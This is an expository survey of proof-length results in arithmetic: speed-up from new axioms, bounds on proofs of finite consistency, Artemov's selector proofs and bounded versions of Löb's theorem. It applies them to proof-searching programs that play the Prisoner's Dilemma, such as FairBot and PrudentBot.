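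Proof length is harder to handle when measured in steps, because there are infinitely many proofs of, say, ten steps. In 1973 Parikh solved part of the problem for a version of PA in which "+1" is the only function symbol. As Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh showed that if some fixed number of steps is enough to prove every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on of a formula, then this version of PA also proves "for all x, A(x)". Let A(x) be the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction of at most x steps. Second-order arithmetic proves all these instances in the same number of steps, because it proves the general statement and then substitutes a numeral. If PA could also prove them all in some fixed number of steps, then by Parikh's result it would prove its own consistency. So no fixed number of steps is enough for PA.

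*On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gives two proofs of Gödel's claim for arithmetic with the usual + and · as function symbols, one using self-referential sentences and one without them. Such an unbounded gap cannot occur when length is counted in symbols rather than steps, because only finitely many sentences have a proof of at most k symbols. The results about steps also depend on the choice of axioms, since an artificial but computable choice gives every theorem of PA a proof with the same small number of steps.

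### Almost any new axiom will do

Axioms other than Con(T) can also shorten proofs. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding a new axiom α to T shortens some proofs by more than any computable function, provided that no algorithm can decide which sentences T + ¬α proves. When T contains PA, this condition holds for every α that T does not prove.

Suppose, for contradiction, that f is a computable function such that any theorem of T with a proof of n symbols in T + α has a proof of at most f(n) symbols in T. For any sentence φ, T + ¬α proves φ exactly if T proves "α or φ". In T + α, "α or φ" has a trivial proof, which states the axiom α and then adds "or φ". Applying f to the length of that proof gives a computable limit for proofs of "α or φ" in T. Checking every string up to this limit would then decide whether T + ¬α proves φ, which no algorithm can do.

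The axiom can even be false. Let T be PA and let α be ¬Con(PA), which gives the theory U from before. If PA is sound, PA + Con(PA) is consistent and undecidable, so adding the false axiom shortens some proofs of true theorems beyond any computable bound. However, the argument only produces sentences of the form "α or φ", which follow trivially from α, so the theorem does not show that a new axiom shortens the proof of anything one wanted to know.

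Pudlak nevertheless finds these results disturbing for people who hope to explain why a conjecture such as P ≠ NP has not been proved. Even if someone showed that the conjecture has no proof of feasible length in ZF, the standard set theory, it might still have a short proof once a natural axiom such as Con(ZF) is added.

Extending a theory can shorten some proofs even when the extension proves nothing new in the original language. Gödel–Bernays set theory, for example, adds classes to ZF and proves exactly the same statements about sets. Let T be a tower of n twos, and consider the statement that no ZF proof of length T ends in a contradiction. Gödel–Bernays has a proof of this statement whose length is polynomial in n, while any proof in ZF has length at least a fixed power of T.

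Apart from the arbitrary φ, all the sentences so far are about proofs. Harvey Friedman found an example about finite trees. His statement is a special case of Kruskal's theorem, which says roughly that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one. PA proves the statement, but the number of symbols in its shortest PA proof is at least the value of an exponential tower of a thousand twos. The statement has a short proof in second-order arithmetic.

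### Short proofs that a long proof exists

T cannot prove G_k in k symbols, but it has a short proof that G_k is provable. The proof, carried out inside T, has two cases. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G_k. If T is consistent, lines 1 to 4 show that it proves G_k. So T proves, without assuming its own consistency, a single theorem that □G_k holds for every k. Substituting 10^100 for k adds only a few hundred symbols. Deriving G_k from □G_k would require an instance of reflection. T proves this instance, because it proves G_k, but has no short proof of it.

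Parikh's 1971 theorem, described earlier, gives the same kind of gap. Its sentence p is equivalent to □□p ≺_g □p, so p is true if □p has a proof with some code x and p has no proof with a code up to g(x). Löb's theorem explains why T proves p:

1. Suppose that T proves □p, by a proof with code x. Check the codes up to g(x). If one of them codes a proof of p, T proves p. If none does, p is true and the check gives T a proof of it.
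2. So if T proves □p, it proves p. T can formalise this argument, which gives ⊢ □□p → □p.
3. This is reflection for the sentence □p, so by Löb's theorem T proves □p. By line 1, it also proves p.

If p were false, T could refute it by a finite computation. A consistent T that proves p cannot also refute it, so p is true, and its shortest proof is longer than some proof of □p by the margin g sets. According to Buss, Parikh also extended the result to sentences with more than one box.

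Pudlak mentions an example without self-reference, from his work with Petr Hájek and Franco Montagna. It concerns the statement that some number equals a tower of 2ⁿ twos, in a weak arithmetic that does not prove that exponentiation always has a value. The proof that this statement is provable has length polynomial in n, but the shortest proof of the statement itself grows exponentially in n.

### Three things a failed search could mean

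Suppose that a program searches for a proof of φ of at most k symbols and finds none. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The search is empty: T has no proof of φ of at most k symbols.
- T has a short refutation: ⊢_k ¬φ.
- T proves the failure: ⊢ ¬□_k φ.

The program has established only that the search is empty. The table gives the implications between the three claims.

| If | then | Assumption | Where it fails |
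|---|---|---|---|
| the search is empty | T proves the failure | none | never |
| T proves the failure | the search is empty | T is consistent | T inconsistent, φ an axiom |
| T has a short refutation | the search is empty | T is consistent | φ and ¬φ both axioms |
| T has a short refutation | T proves the failure | none | never |
| the search is empty | T has a short refutation | not valid in general | φ = G_k |
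| T proves the failure | T has a short refutation | not valid in general | φ = G_k |

In the rows that require consistency, the examples use a k large enough to cover the axioms. An inconsistent T proves every sentence, so it proves that a search failed even if the search found a proof. For the third row, it is enough that T has no contradiction of at most 2k + c symbols, where c is a small constant, because a proof of φ and a proof of ¬φ, each of at most k symbols, would combine into a contradiction that short.

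The fourth row needs no assumption. If T is consistent and there is a short refutation, the search finds nothing, and T proves that it finds nothing. If T is inconsistent, it proves this anyway, because it proves every statement.

The last two rows matter most to a program. If T is consistent, a search through proofs of at most k symbols finds no proof of G_k, and T proves that there is none that short. T has no refutation of G_k of any length. The sentence ¬G_k is false and has no proof, but a refutation of it is a proof of G_k and so has more than k symbols. If T is Σ1-sound, the ordinary Gödel sentence G has neither a proof nor a refutation of any length. A program with limit k therefore gets the same result for G_k, ¬G_k and G, because it finds no proof of any of them.

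Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof system is sound, so a successful search guarantees that φ is true, but soundness does not guarantee that φ is false when the search fails.

Even the first row is less useful to a program than it looks, because the proof that a search fails can be too long for the program to find. For G_k, that proof must have nearly k symbols or more, because adding a few lines, whose length grows only with the logarithm of k, turns it into a proof of G_k, which has no short proof. This limits what programs can prove when their choices depend on a search having failed.

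FairBot_k, which cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, can go wrong for this reason. Suppose the opponent ignores FairBot_k, searches for a proof of G_m of at most m symbols, and cooperates if there is none. The opponent's code is short because it contains m only as a numeral. If T is consistent, the opponent cooperates, as anyone who trusts T can quickly see. But a proof in T that the opponent cooperates could be extended to a proof of G_m with little added length, so if m is much larger than k, FairBot_k finds no proof and defects. If FairBot_k searched for proofs in T + Con(T) with a reasonably large k, it would find a proof that this opponent cooperates and would cooperate too. But an opponent built from the bounded Gödel sentences of T + Con(T) would make it fail in the same way.

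### Why no computable limit is large enough

For any particular φ, some length limit is large enough that a search up to it will find a proof of φ if one exists. If φ has a proof, the length of that proof is large enough, and if it has none, any limit is. But no program can compute such a limit for every φ.

Calude and Staiger prove by contradiction that no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Suppose that f is a computable function and that every theorem of T with n symbols has a proof shorter than f(n). A program could then decide whether T proves a given sentence of n symbols by computing f(n) and checking every shorter string. If none of them is a proof, the sentence is not a theorem. But no program can decide provability in T if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic.

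For every computable function f, infinitely many theorems have no proof shorter than f(n), where n is the length of the theorem. For example, f(n) could be 2ⁿ or a tower of n twos. No algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of this kind.

The result does not cover theories in which provability is decidable. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and an algorithm can compute a sufficient limit on proof length for each one. If a search up to that limit finds no proof of φ, then ¬φ is provable. The same holds in PA, but only for restricted classes of sentences. For example, if φ is the claim that a certain program halts with output 1 within t steps, a trace of those steps gives a proof or refutation of φ in T, and one can compute a bound on its length from t and the program.

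In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly the best possible machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, one could choose n so large that when the machine finds nothing, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". According to Buss, the problem is NP-complete, so a machine that fast would mean that P = NP. Buss thinks this unlikely because mathematics seems inherently difficult for people and machines alike. He also proved Gödel's claim that the time must grow at least in proportion to n. Even if Gödel's machine found no proof of a conjecture, the conjecture could still be a theorem whose proofs are all too long for anyone to write down.

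## How long it takes a theory to prove that a search will find no contradiction

The finite consistency statement Con_T(k) means that no proof in T of at most k symbols derives a contradiction. A consistent T proves Con_T(k) for each k, but it does not prove the single sentence "for all k, Con_T(k)", which is equivalent to Con(T).

Each statement Con_T(k) has only about lg k symbols, so its proof could in principle be very short, but a proof that checks every string takes exponentially many symbols in k. The length of the shortest proof matters for programs with length limits, because a program with limit k can use the fact that another program's search found nothing only if a proof of that fact fits within k symbols.

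### The known bounds

Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con_T(k) in T has at least k^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and asked whether T has proofs of length polynomial in k. He never published the proof, though he returned to this "Finite Goedel's Theorem" decades later in *Goedel's Second*. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that many theories do have polynomial-length proofs, and he sharpened both bounds in 1987. His *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2017) surveys the results.

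| Shortest proof of Con_T(k) in T | Year | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| at least k^ε symbols | 1979 | consistent theories that contain a weak base arithmetic and have quickly recognisable axioms |
| at most polynomially many symbols in k | 1986 | finitely axiomatised sequential theories, and also PA and ZF |
| at least about k/(lg k)² symbols | 1987 | proof systems with Rosser's C-rule |
| at most about k symbols | 1987 | finitely axiomatised sequential theories with the C-rule |

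In the last two rows, "about" means up to a constant factor. A sequential theory is, roughly, one that can code finite sequences of the objects it is about. The C-rule allows a proof to go from "some x satisfies φ" to "c satisfies φ", where c is a new name. Later lines can then use c without repeating φ, which shortens proofs.

Urquhart (2018) cited the 1987 lower bound in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, when discussing the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2^1000 symbols. If the hidden constant were 1, a proof of that statement in PA would need about 2^1000/1000² symbols, or roughly 10^295, which is far too long to write down and show to a sceptic.

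### Why the proofs cannot be very short

Friedman's and Pudlák's lower bounds come from Gödel's argument, with the bounded Gödel sentence G_k ("This sentence has no proof in T of at most k symbols") in place of G. The argument below uses the earlier rules for bounded boxes. ℰ is the proof expansion function, and r stands for small increases in proof length that grow only as some power of lg k.

Reason inside T, and suppose that G_k has a proof of at most k symbols.

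1. □_k G_k, by assumption.
2. □_{k+r} ¬□_k G_k, because adding the equivalence and a modus ponens step to the proof of G_k gives a proof of ¬□_k G_k.
3. □_{ℰ(k)} □_k G_k, by internal necessitation.
4. □_m (0 = 1), by combining the proofs in lines 2 and 3, where m is about k + ℰ(k).

So T proves that if Con_T(m) holds, then G_k has no proof of at most k symbols. T therefore proves Con_T(m) → G_k. These steps work for a variable k, so T can prove them once as a general theorem, and each instance then takes only r symbols.

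Suppose T has a proof of Con_T(m) with s symbols. Adding the instance of Con_T(m) → G_k gives a proof of G_k with about s + r symbols. If T is consistent, every proof of G_k has more than k symbols, so s is greater than about k − r.

The bound depends on how much larger m is than k, and therefore on ℰ. If ℰ(k) is k^d for some d > 1, then m is about k^d and the proof of Con_T(m) needs about m^(1/d) symbols. Duclaux and colleagues proved internal necessitation for their version of PA with a polynomial of degree 16, which would make the exponent about 1/16. If ℰ(k) were 10k, as in the earlier invented example, m would be about 11k and the bound about m/11. Shorter ways to verify proofs inside T therefore raise the lower bound on the length of consistency proofs.

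Pudlák points out that the second incompleteness theorem follows from this bound. Suppose T is consistent and proves "for all k, Con_T(k)". Substituting a numeral for k then gives a proof of each Con_T(k) whose length grows only with lg k. But k^ε eventually exceeds any multiple of lg k, so for large k these proofs would be shorter than the lower bound allows. With the constants used earlier, a general proof of 5,000 symbols would yield a proof of 10,343 symbols for k = 10^100, while a lower bound with ε = 1/16 would require about 1.8 million.

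Pudlák admits that this is a roundabout way to prove Gödel's theorem, but he has also used estimates of this kind to prove something new. He showed that Buss's bounded arithmetic S₂ does not prove a restricted form of consistency even for S¹₂, a fragment that appears to be weaker. This ruled out one approach to proving that the two theories differ.

### Why they need not be enormous

The upper bound uses the same method as Verbrugge and Visser's work on bounded reflection. A formula Tr_k defines truth for formulas of at most k symbols. With it, T proves that every line of a proof of at most k symbols is true, so no line is 0 = 1.

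The difficult part is keeping the lengths of Tr_k and the proofs about it polynomial in k. The definition of Tr_k has up to k stages, each defining truth for more complex formulas in terms of truth for simpler ones. If each stage contained two copies of the previous definition, Tr_k would have around 2^k symbols, so each stage can contain only one. The proofs that the axioms are true according to Tr_k and that the rules preserve truth need similar care to stay polynomial in length.

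If T has finitely many axioms, T can prove one by one that they are true. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, but they all follow one pattern. A single induction axiom for the formula "φ is true of n according to Tr_k", with φ as a variable, gives induction for every formula φ of at most k symbols.

A theory with an arbitrary infinite list of axioms may not have polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency. Pudlák, prompted by a question from Fedor Pakhomov, takes two theories S and T such that S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(k). (Such pairs exist if a conjecture described below is true.) He then adds to S, for every number N, the axiom that N does not code a proof of a contradiction in T. S already proved each of these axioms by a finite check, so the extended theory S′ has exactly the same theorems as S. But a contradiction in T would produce a contradiction in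 S′ that is not much longer. S′ therefore has no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency, because they would give S polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(k). So two theories with the same theorems can differ in how hard it is for each to prove its own finite consistency.

### Proving consistency one derivation at a time

The truth-definition argument gives a procedure for producing proofs, and PA can prove that the procedure always works. Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that PA proves its own consistency in this way.

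Artemov's claim depends on what consistency means. He argues that Hilbert treated it as a series of statements "D does not derive a contradiction", one for each derivation D. A consistency proof would then have two parts: an operation that produces a proof of the statement for any given D, which Artemov calls a selector, and a proof that the operation always succeeds. For PA he constructs a computable function s such that

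⊢ ∀x (s(x) codes a PA-proof that x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1).

Given a derivation D, the selector forms the conjunction of all the formulas in D and picks a truth definition that covers it. D can be extended to a proof of the conjunction, so PA proves that the conjunction is true by this definition. PA also proves that 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, so 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

None of this contradicts Gödel, because the displayed theorem is not Con(PA). PA would need reflection to get from "PA proves that x is not a contradiction" to "x is not a contradiction", with x as a variable. Artemov argues that mathematicians accept this kind of proof elsewhere. For example, complete induction has one instance for each formula, and textbooks prove it by showing how to derive any instance from ordinary induction. Everyone counts it as a theorem of arithmetic. Artemov also argues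 that Con(PA) is stronger than the series. Some structures that satisfy PA's axioms contain an element that is not an ordinary number but meets the definition of a code for a contradiction. Con(PA) is false in these structures, although every statement in the series is true in them.

The weakest point is that the formal definition of a selector proof admits something that is obviously not a proof of consistency, as Artemov himself shows. His example is a selector that first checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check. If x does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive that x does not code such a proof. PA easily verifies that this selector always delivers a proof. T uses the same two-case argument to prove that all instances of bounded reflection are provable. Artemov replies that the second case produces a fake proof, so this selector establishes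 the series of formulas without establishing consistency. But this selector and a genuine one both meet the formal definition, so telling them apart takes informal judgement.

Artemov's construction also works for every theory that extends PA, including U = PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency, and theories that are actually inconsistent. He accepts that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

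A reply to the original 2019 version of his argument, *Provability of Consistency*, objects that the argument does not revive the central aim of Hilbert's programme. Hilbert wanted to justify a strong theory from within a weaker one, and Gödel's theorem still prevents this. If a weak theory W proved that every theorem of PA of the form "all numbers pass this test" is true, it would also prove Con(W), because Con(W) has that form and PA typically proves it. Gödel's theorem rules this out if W is consistent. The objection does not depend on whether Con(W) is the right way to express consistency.

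Artemov makes a good case that "PA cannot prove its own consistency" is a loose summary of Gödel's theorem, but Artemov's own theorem changes little for a program with a length limit. To show that a search up to k symbols fails, the program needs Con_T(k), which covers all strings up to that length, whereas the selector gives a proof about only one string.

The series reading also has a Gödelian limit. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). A proof of □(0 = 1) in PA gives a contradiction in PA + Con(PA), so a selector proof would provide, for every x, a PA-proof that x does not code a proof of □(0 = 1). If some x did code one, PA would also prove that it does, and PA would be inconsistent. PA could formalise this argument and so prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem PA would then prove □(0 = 1),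 which is impossible if PA is Σ1-sound. PA does prove each finite consistency statement for PA + Con(PA), by checking every string, but it cannot prove that these checks will always succeed.

### The consistency of stronger theories

PA can prove that PA + Con(PA) has no contradiction up to a given length by checking every string up to that length, but this takes exponentially many symbols, and nobody knows whether a better method exists in PA. In 1986 Pudlák asked more generally whether T has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of T + Con(T), and he expects that it does not. His truth-definition argument fails here because T would have to prove that the axioms of T + Con(T) are true, and Con(T) is one of them.

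Pudlák has two conjectures. The weaker is that for every theory S there is some consistent theory T for which S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(k). The stronger is that this happens whenever T proves Con(S). He regards the weaker one as the real finite counterpart of Gödel's theorem. In his view, the important point is that no theory can prove the consistency of all the others. He thinks it matters little that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, since such a proof would be worthless to anyone who doubted the theory.

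He gives a reason to think adding Con(S) is the right amount of extra strength. If R has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. So if every theory had such proofs for the theory obtained by adding its own consistency statement, it would also have them for the result of repeating that step any fixed number of times. This is hard to believe, because each repetition gives a much stronger theory.

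A proof of either conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ co-NP, and hence that P ≠ NP, so nobody expects one soon. When a statement Con_T(k) is false, the proof of a contradiction in T is a fairly short certificate that it is false. If NP = co-NP, true statements Con_T(k) would have certificates of polynomial length too. One could then build a theory S that has every true Con_T(k) as an axiom, padded with its certificate so that a program can quickly recognise it. S would have polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(k) for every consistent T, which would contradict both conjectures.

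Joosten calls such a theory S a fast consistency prover. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák proved that one exists if and only if propositional logic has an optimal proof system, one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. It is not known whether this would imply NP = co-NP. Joosten finds it hard to believe that fast consistency provers exist, because T could contain an axiom about enormous infinite sets that nothing in S covers, and a proof in S would then seem to have to list all the strings. Yet the prover constructed in Krajíček and Pudlák's proof is just a weak arithmetic plus the assumption that the optimal system proves only tautologies. Joosten also shows that no theory could do the same for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can merely enumerate.

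In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes*, Kolář (2026) restates Friedman's and Pudlák's bounds and derives the second incompleteness theorem from them, but also claims that Gödel's theorems make the definition of NP unsatisfiable. This does not follow, because the set of sentences with a T-proof below some polynomial length is in NP, and the definition does not require that set to contain every theorem of T or every true sentence. Kolář concedes that the defining condition "holds trivially" for this set. Kolář also claims that the propositional versions of the consistency statements have no polynomial-length proofs in the system built from T. The lower bound does not show this, because it is exponential in the length of the sentence Con_T(k), which is about lg k, whereas the propositional version needs variables for the symbols of a possible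 proof, so its length grows with k itself.

### How much stronger is strong enough

Adding a sentence that S cannot prove does not always make finite consistency hard to prove, even though almost any new axiom shortens some proofs enormously. Pavel Hrubeš showed that for a finitely axiomatised sequential theory S and any consistent extension T with quickly recognisable axioms, there is a true sentence φ that T does not prove, although S has proofs of length polynomial in k that S + φ has no proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols.

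His φ is related to Rosser's sentence. It is equivalent to the claim that if φ has a T-proof of n symbols, then ¬φ has an S-proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols. S can prove as follows that ¬φ has no short proof.

1. Fewer than k strings are so short that 2ⁿ is below k. S checks that none of them is a T-proof of φ, which takes polynomially many symbols.
2. Suppose that S had a proof of ¬φ with at most k symbols. That proof would be short enough to match every remaining T-proof of φ, so φ would be true.
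3. S can turn this argument into a proof of φ of polynomial length. Together with the proof of ¬φ, it gives a contradiction in S of at most m symbols, where m is polynomial in k.
4. S has a polynomial-length proof of Con_S(m), so it refutes the supposition in line 2.

If ¬φ has no short proof in S, then S + φ has no short contradiction. The trick works because 2ⁿ is so large that only a few strings need individual checking.

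*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a natural example, rather than a sentence built for the purpose. Let IΣ_n be the part of PA that permits induction only for formulas with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is". PA proves that each IΣ_n is consistent, but it cannot prove this for all n at once, because every PA-proof uses only finitely many axioms and so belongs to some IΣ_n.

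Let F be the function F_ε₀, which is computable and has a value for every n. PA proves for each particular n that F(n) has a value, but F grows so fast that PA cannot prove the general statement that F always has a value. The slow consistency statement Con\*(PA) is the sentence "for every n, if F(n) has a value, then IΣ_n is consistent". Since F always has a value, Con\*(PA) is true exactly if Con(PA) is. But this equivalence depends on a fact that PA cannot prove, and Con\*(PA) is a much weaker axiom than Con(PA). PA does not prove Con\*(PA), and PA + Con\*(PA) still does not prove Con(PA).

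Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs that PA + Con\*(PA) has no contradiction of at most k symbols. They first prove in the weak theory IΣ₁ that, for every k, if F(k) has a value, then there is no such contradiction. They then use a streamlined version of a method that Gerhard Gentzen used for induction along infinite ordinals to show that PA has polynomial-length proofs that F(k) has a value.

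The general theorem fails if one replaces Con\*(PA) with Con(PA), so this approach cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture. Con(PA) is much stronger than Con\*(PA), since it is equivalent to iterating slow consistency ε₀ times, where ε₀ is an infinite ordinal. Still, the example shows that PA sometimes has short proofs of the finite consistency statements of a theory stronger than itself, and that these proofs need not be long just because PA cannot prove the theory's full consistency.

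### When both searches have the same limit

Suppose a program with limit k needs to prove that another program's search, also with limit k, will fail. This is impossible for some searches. One example is the earlier program that searches for a proof that it will defect, because T needs more than k symbols to prove that this search fails. But that program refers to itself in a contrived way, so the example doesn't show whether searches for plainly false sentences cause the same problem.

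Duclaux and colleagues show that even these lead to an open problem. Their program CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to that of another program, CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. FairBot_k, which they call DupocBot, has different code from CupodBot, so if T is sound, the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBot_k will cooperate in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

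A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails is almost a proof of the finite consistency statement Con_T(k). If T could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would turn that proof into a proof of any sentence, including the false one that CupodTrollBot tries to prove. More precisely, if FairBot_k finds its proof, then T can prove Con_T(j), where j is k minus a constant multiple of lg k, and the proof has at most k symbols plus a constant multiple of (lg k)².

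The known bounds do not settle whether the proof can fit within length k. The lower bound, about k/(lg k)², is less than k, so it does not rule this out. The upper bound is about k times a constant, which would have to be small enough. That bound is also for finitely axiomatised theories, while Duclaux and colleagues use an extension of PA. The answer may differ between proof systems, since details such as abbreviations affect constant factors.

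Duclaux and colleagues call a pairing of programs a floor if its outcome depends on a question of this kind. Let φ_k be the true sentence that one of the programs is trying to prove. The hinge of the floor is the statement ⊢_k φ_k, which means that φ_k has a proof of at most k symbols. The program's search finds a proof if the hinge is true and fails if it is false, although φ_k is true in both cases. For large k, each case leads to a definite outcome, but nobody knows which case holds.

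The table gives some of the pairings that depend on a hinge. C means cooperation, D means defection, and the first program's action is listed first. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves within k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CupodBot defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. EBot is another program in their library.

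| Pairing | Negative side | Positive side |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k and CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot and FairBot_k | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot and CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot and EBot | D, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and CupodBot | D, C | D, D |

FairBot_k's games against EBot and against DBot, which simulates its opponent, also depend on a hinge. If the hinge resolves negatively, FairBot_k defects while the other program cooperates. The game between CupodBot and CIMCIC has two hinges. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If only CupodBot finds one, both defect. If neither does, CupodBot cooperates while CIMCIC defects.

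Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings in their main table of twelve programs and give only lower bounds for the other nine. They report results for the negative side by convention, without claiming that it is correct, and repeat their analysis for the positive side. In simulations where more successful programs spread through a population of eight types, every sampled population ended up fully cooperative on the negative side, and 95.9% did on the positive side.

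This uncertainty can matter for PrudentBot, which cooperates with a copy of itself only if it can prove that the copy would defect against a program that always defects. That requires proving that the copy's search would fail. In the original version without length limits, PrudentBot makes this check in PA + Con(PA), since PA cannot prove that an unlimited search fails. Duclaux and colleagues have all their programs search in one system, so PrudentBot can only be given a larger limit. By Pudlák's upper bound, a limit that is a suitable polynomial in the opponent's limit is large enough for the proof. But two programs cannot each have a much larger limit than the other. Adding Con(T) as an axiom for such checks avoids this problem, because it makes the proofs of Con_T(k) short.

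## The form of Löb's theorem that holds for bounded proofs

Löb's theorem gives a proof of φ from a proof of □φ → φ, but the code of a program that stops searching at k symbols gives only □_k φ → φ. Critch makes the same point in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* about a FairBot that searches for proofs of at most 10^100 symbols. Critch asks whether proof-searching agents behave strangely only because their resources are unlimited, just as only an infinite set can be the same size as one of its proper subsets.

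T proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ, true or false, by checking every string of at most k symbols. A bounded Löb's theorem therefore needs a premise that such checking cannot satisfy. In 2012 Vladimir Slepnev required the proof of the implication to be much shorter than k. In 2016 Critch required a single proof that covers every k.

### Slepnev's theorems with two limits

Slepnev first proved a bounded version of the second incompleteness theorem. It states that there is a computable function f such that, for every number n and every theory T that contains PA and whose theorems a program can list:

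If ⊢_n Con_T(f(n)), then T is inconsistent.

So a consistent theory cannot prove in n symbols that it has no f(n)-symbol proof of a contradiction. The proof of this result uses a program R with a search limit g(n) somewhat larger than n.

```
program R:
    for each string s of at most g(n) symbols:
        if s is a proof in T that R prints something:
            halt without printing
        if s is a proof in T that R prints nothing:
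            print something and halt
    halt without printing
```

R does the opposite of what the first proof it finds predicts, an idea that goes back to Rosser. Suppose that ⊢_n Con_T(f(n)).

1. If R finds a proof, T also has a second proof, which follows R's run step by step and shows that R did the opposite. Together they give a contradiction of roughly 2^g(n) symbols.
2. Slepnev chooses f(n) to be larger than that. So Con_T(f(n)) implies that R finds no proof and therefore prints nothing.
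3. T can carry out this reasoning itself. It only has to prove that the long second proof would exist, without writing it out. So T proves in slightly more than n symbols that R prints nothing.
4. This proof fits within g(n), so R finds it or an earlier one. By line 1, T is inconsistent.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem follows by an argument that Slepnev learned from Scott Aaronson and attributes to Saul Kripke or Georg Kreisel:

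If ⊢_n □_f(n) S → S, then ⊢ S.

The premise means that T proves in n symbols that if S is false, S has no proof of at most f(n) symbols. Any proof of a contradiction in T + ¬S can be turned into a proof of S in T that is only slightly longer. So, up to small changes in n and f(n), T + ¬S proves in n symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. By the bounded incompleteness theorem, T + ¬S is inconsistent, so T proves S.

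The gap between n and f(n) is exponential because R acts on the *first* proof it finds. Proving in T what R does requires checking every earlier string, which is also why Rosser-style comparisons of proofs require long proofs. The bounded Gödel sentence doesn't need this check because any proof of it within the limit refutes it, regardless of which strings come earlier. One reader suggested that R should only try strings that begin with the assumed proof of Con_T(f(n)), which might reduce f(n) to about n², but Slepnev kept what he called the "overkill bound".

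One reader objected to a draft's statement that R finds no proofs if T is consistent, saying that this conclusion requires T to be sound. Slepnev deleted the statement because the argument doesn't use it. Another reader objected to the phrase "a falsehood" in Slepnev's description of what T proves, because PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a falsehood without being inconsistent and T cannot define truth for its own sentences. Slepnev replied that he meant a proof of 0 = 1.

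A more serious objection is that the premise, Con_T(f(n)), may not fit in n symbols, which would make the theorem vacuously true. It can fit if f has a short definition, as exponential functions do, because T can then refer to f(n) with a formula that defines f and a numeral for n, which takes only about lg n symbols plus a constant. The binary numeral for f(n) would be too long, since f(n) is larger than 2ⁿ and its numeral therefore has more than n digits.

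### Sentences that mention their own limit

Slepnev's theorem doesn't settle what SelfSearch_k does. The sentence φ_k, which states that SelfSearch_k outputs 1, contains a numeral for k, so even a direct proof of □_k φ_k → φ_k from the code has length proportional to log₂ k. Suppose the proof has n = 1,000 log₂ k symbols. The theorem applies only if f(n) ≤ k, but f(n) is larger than 2ⁿ, which is k^1000. Increasing k doesn't help, because the required limit grows even faster. If f(n) were n², the requirement would be k ≥ (1,000 log₂ k)², which holds for every k above about 883 million.

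The lower bounds of Friedman and Pudlák have only a polynomial gap and look more useful here. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that he could probably have cited Pudlák for a fairly quick proof if the agents had not referred to the lengths of the proofs about them. When S is φ_k, Slepnev's argument uses the theory T + ¬φ_k, which is different for every k. A lower bound of k^ε for one fixed theory does not guarantee that the same ε and constants work for all of these theories.

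Several people had told Critch that they expected bounded agents to cooperate as unbounded ones do. He was suspicious because he had never seen a satisfactory proof, and sometimes nobody has written up a proof because the claim is false.

### A theorem about all limits at once

Critch (2016) proved the following theorem. Let p(k) be a formula whose only free variable is k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If

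⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

then there is a number K such that

⊢ ∀k > K p(k).

Inside a box, p(k) stands for the sentence with the numeral for k filled in. "Fast enough" means that for every constant C, f(k) is eventually larger than ℰ(C lg k), where ℰ is the proof expansion function, which bounds the length of the proof needed to verify another proof inside T. If ℰ is linear, f only has to grow faster than every constant multiple of lg k, as f(k) = k does.

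The theorem implies that SelfSearch_k outputs 1 when k is large. Take f(k) = k and let p(k) be φ_k. A single proof about the source code, with k as a variable, establishes the premise for all k. The theorem then gives a single proof that φ_k holds for every k > K. Substituting a numeral for k gives a proof of each such φ_k whose length grows only with lg k. For large k that proof fits within the limit, so the program's search finds a proof. The same argument applies to two copies of FairBot_k.

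The ordinary theorem is a special case. If k does not appear in p and T proves that f is unbounded, then "for all k, □_f(k) p → p" is equivalent to □p → p, and the conclusion is ⊢ p.

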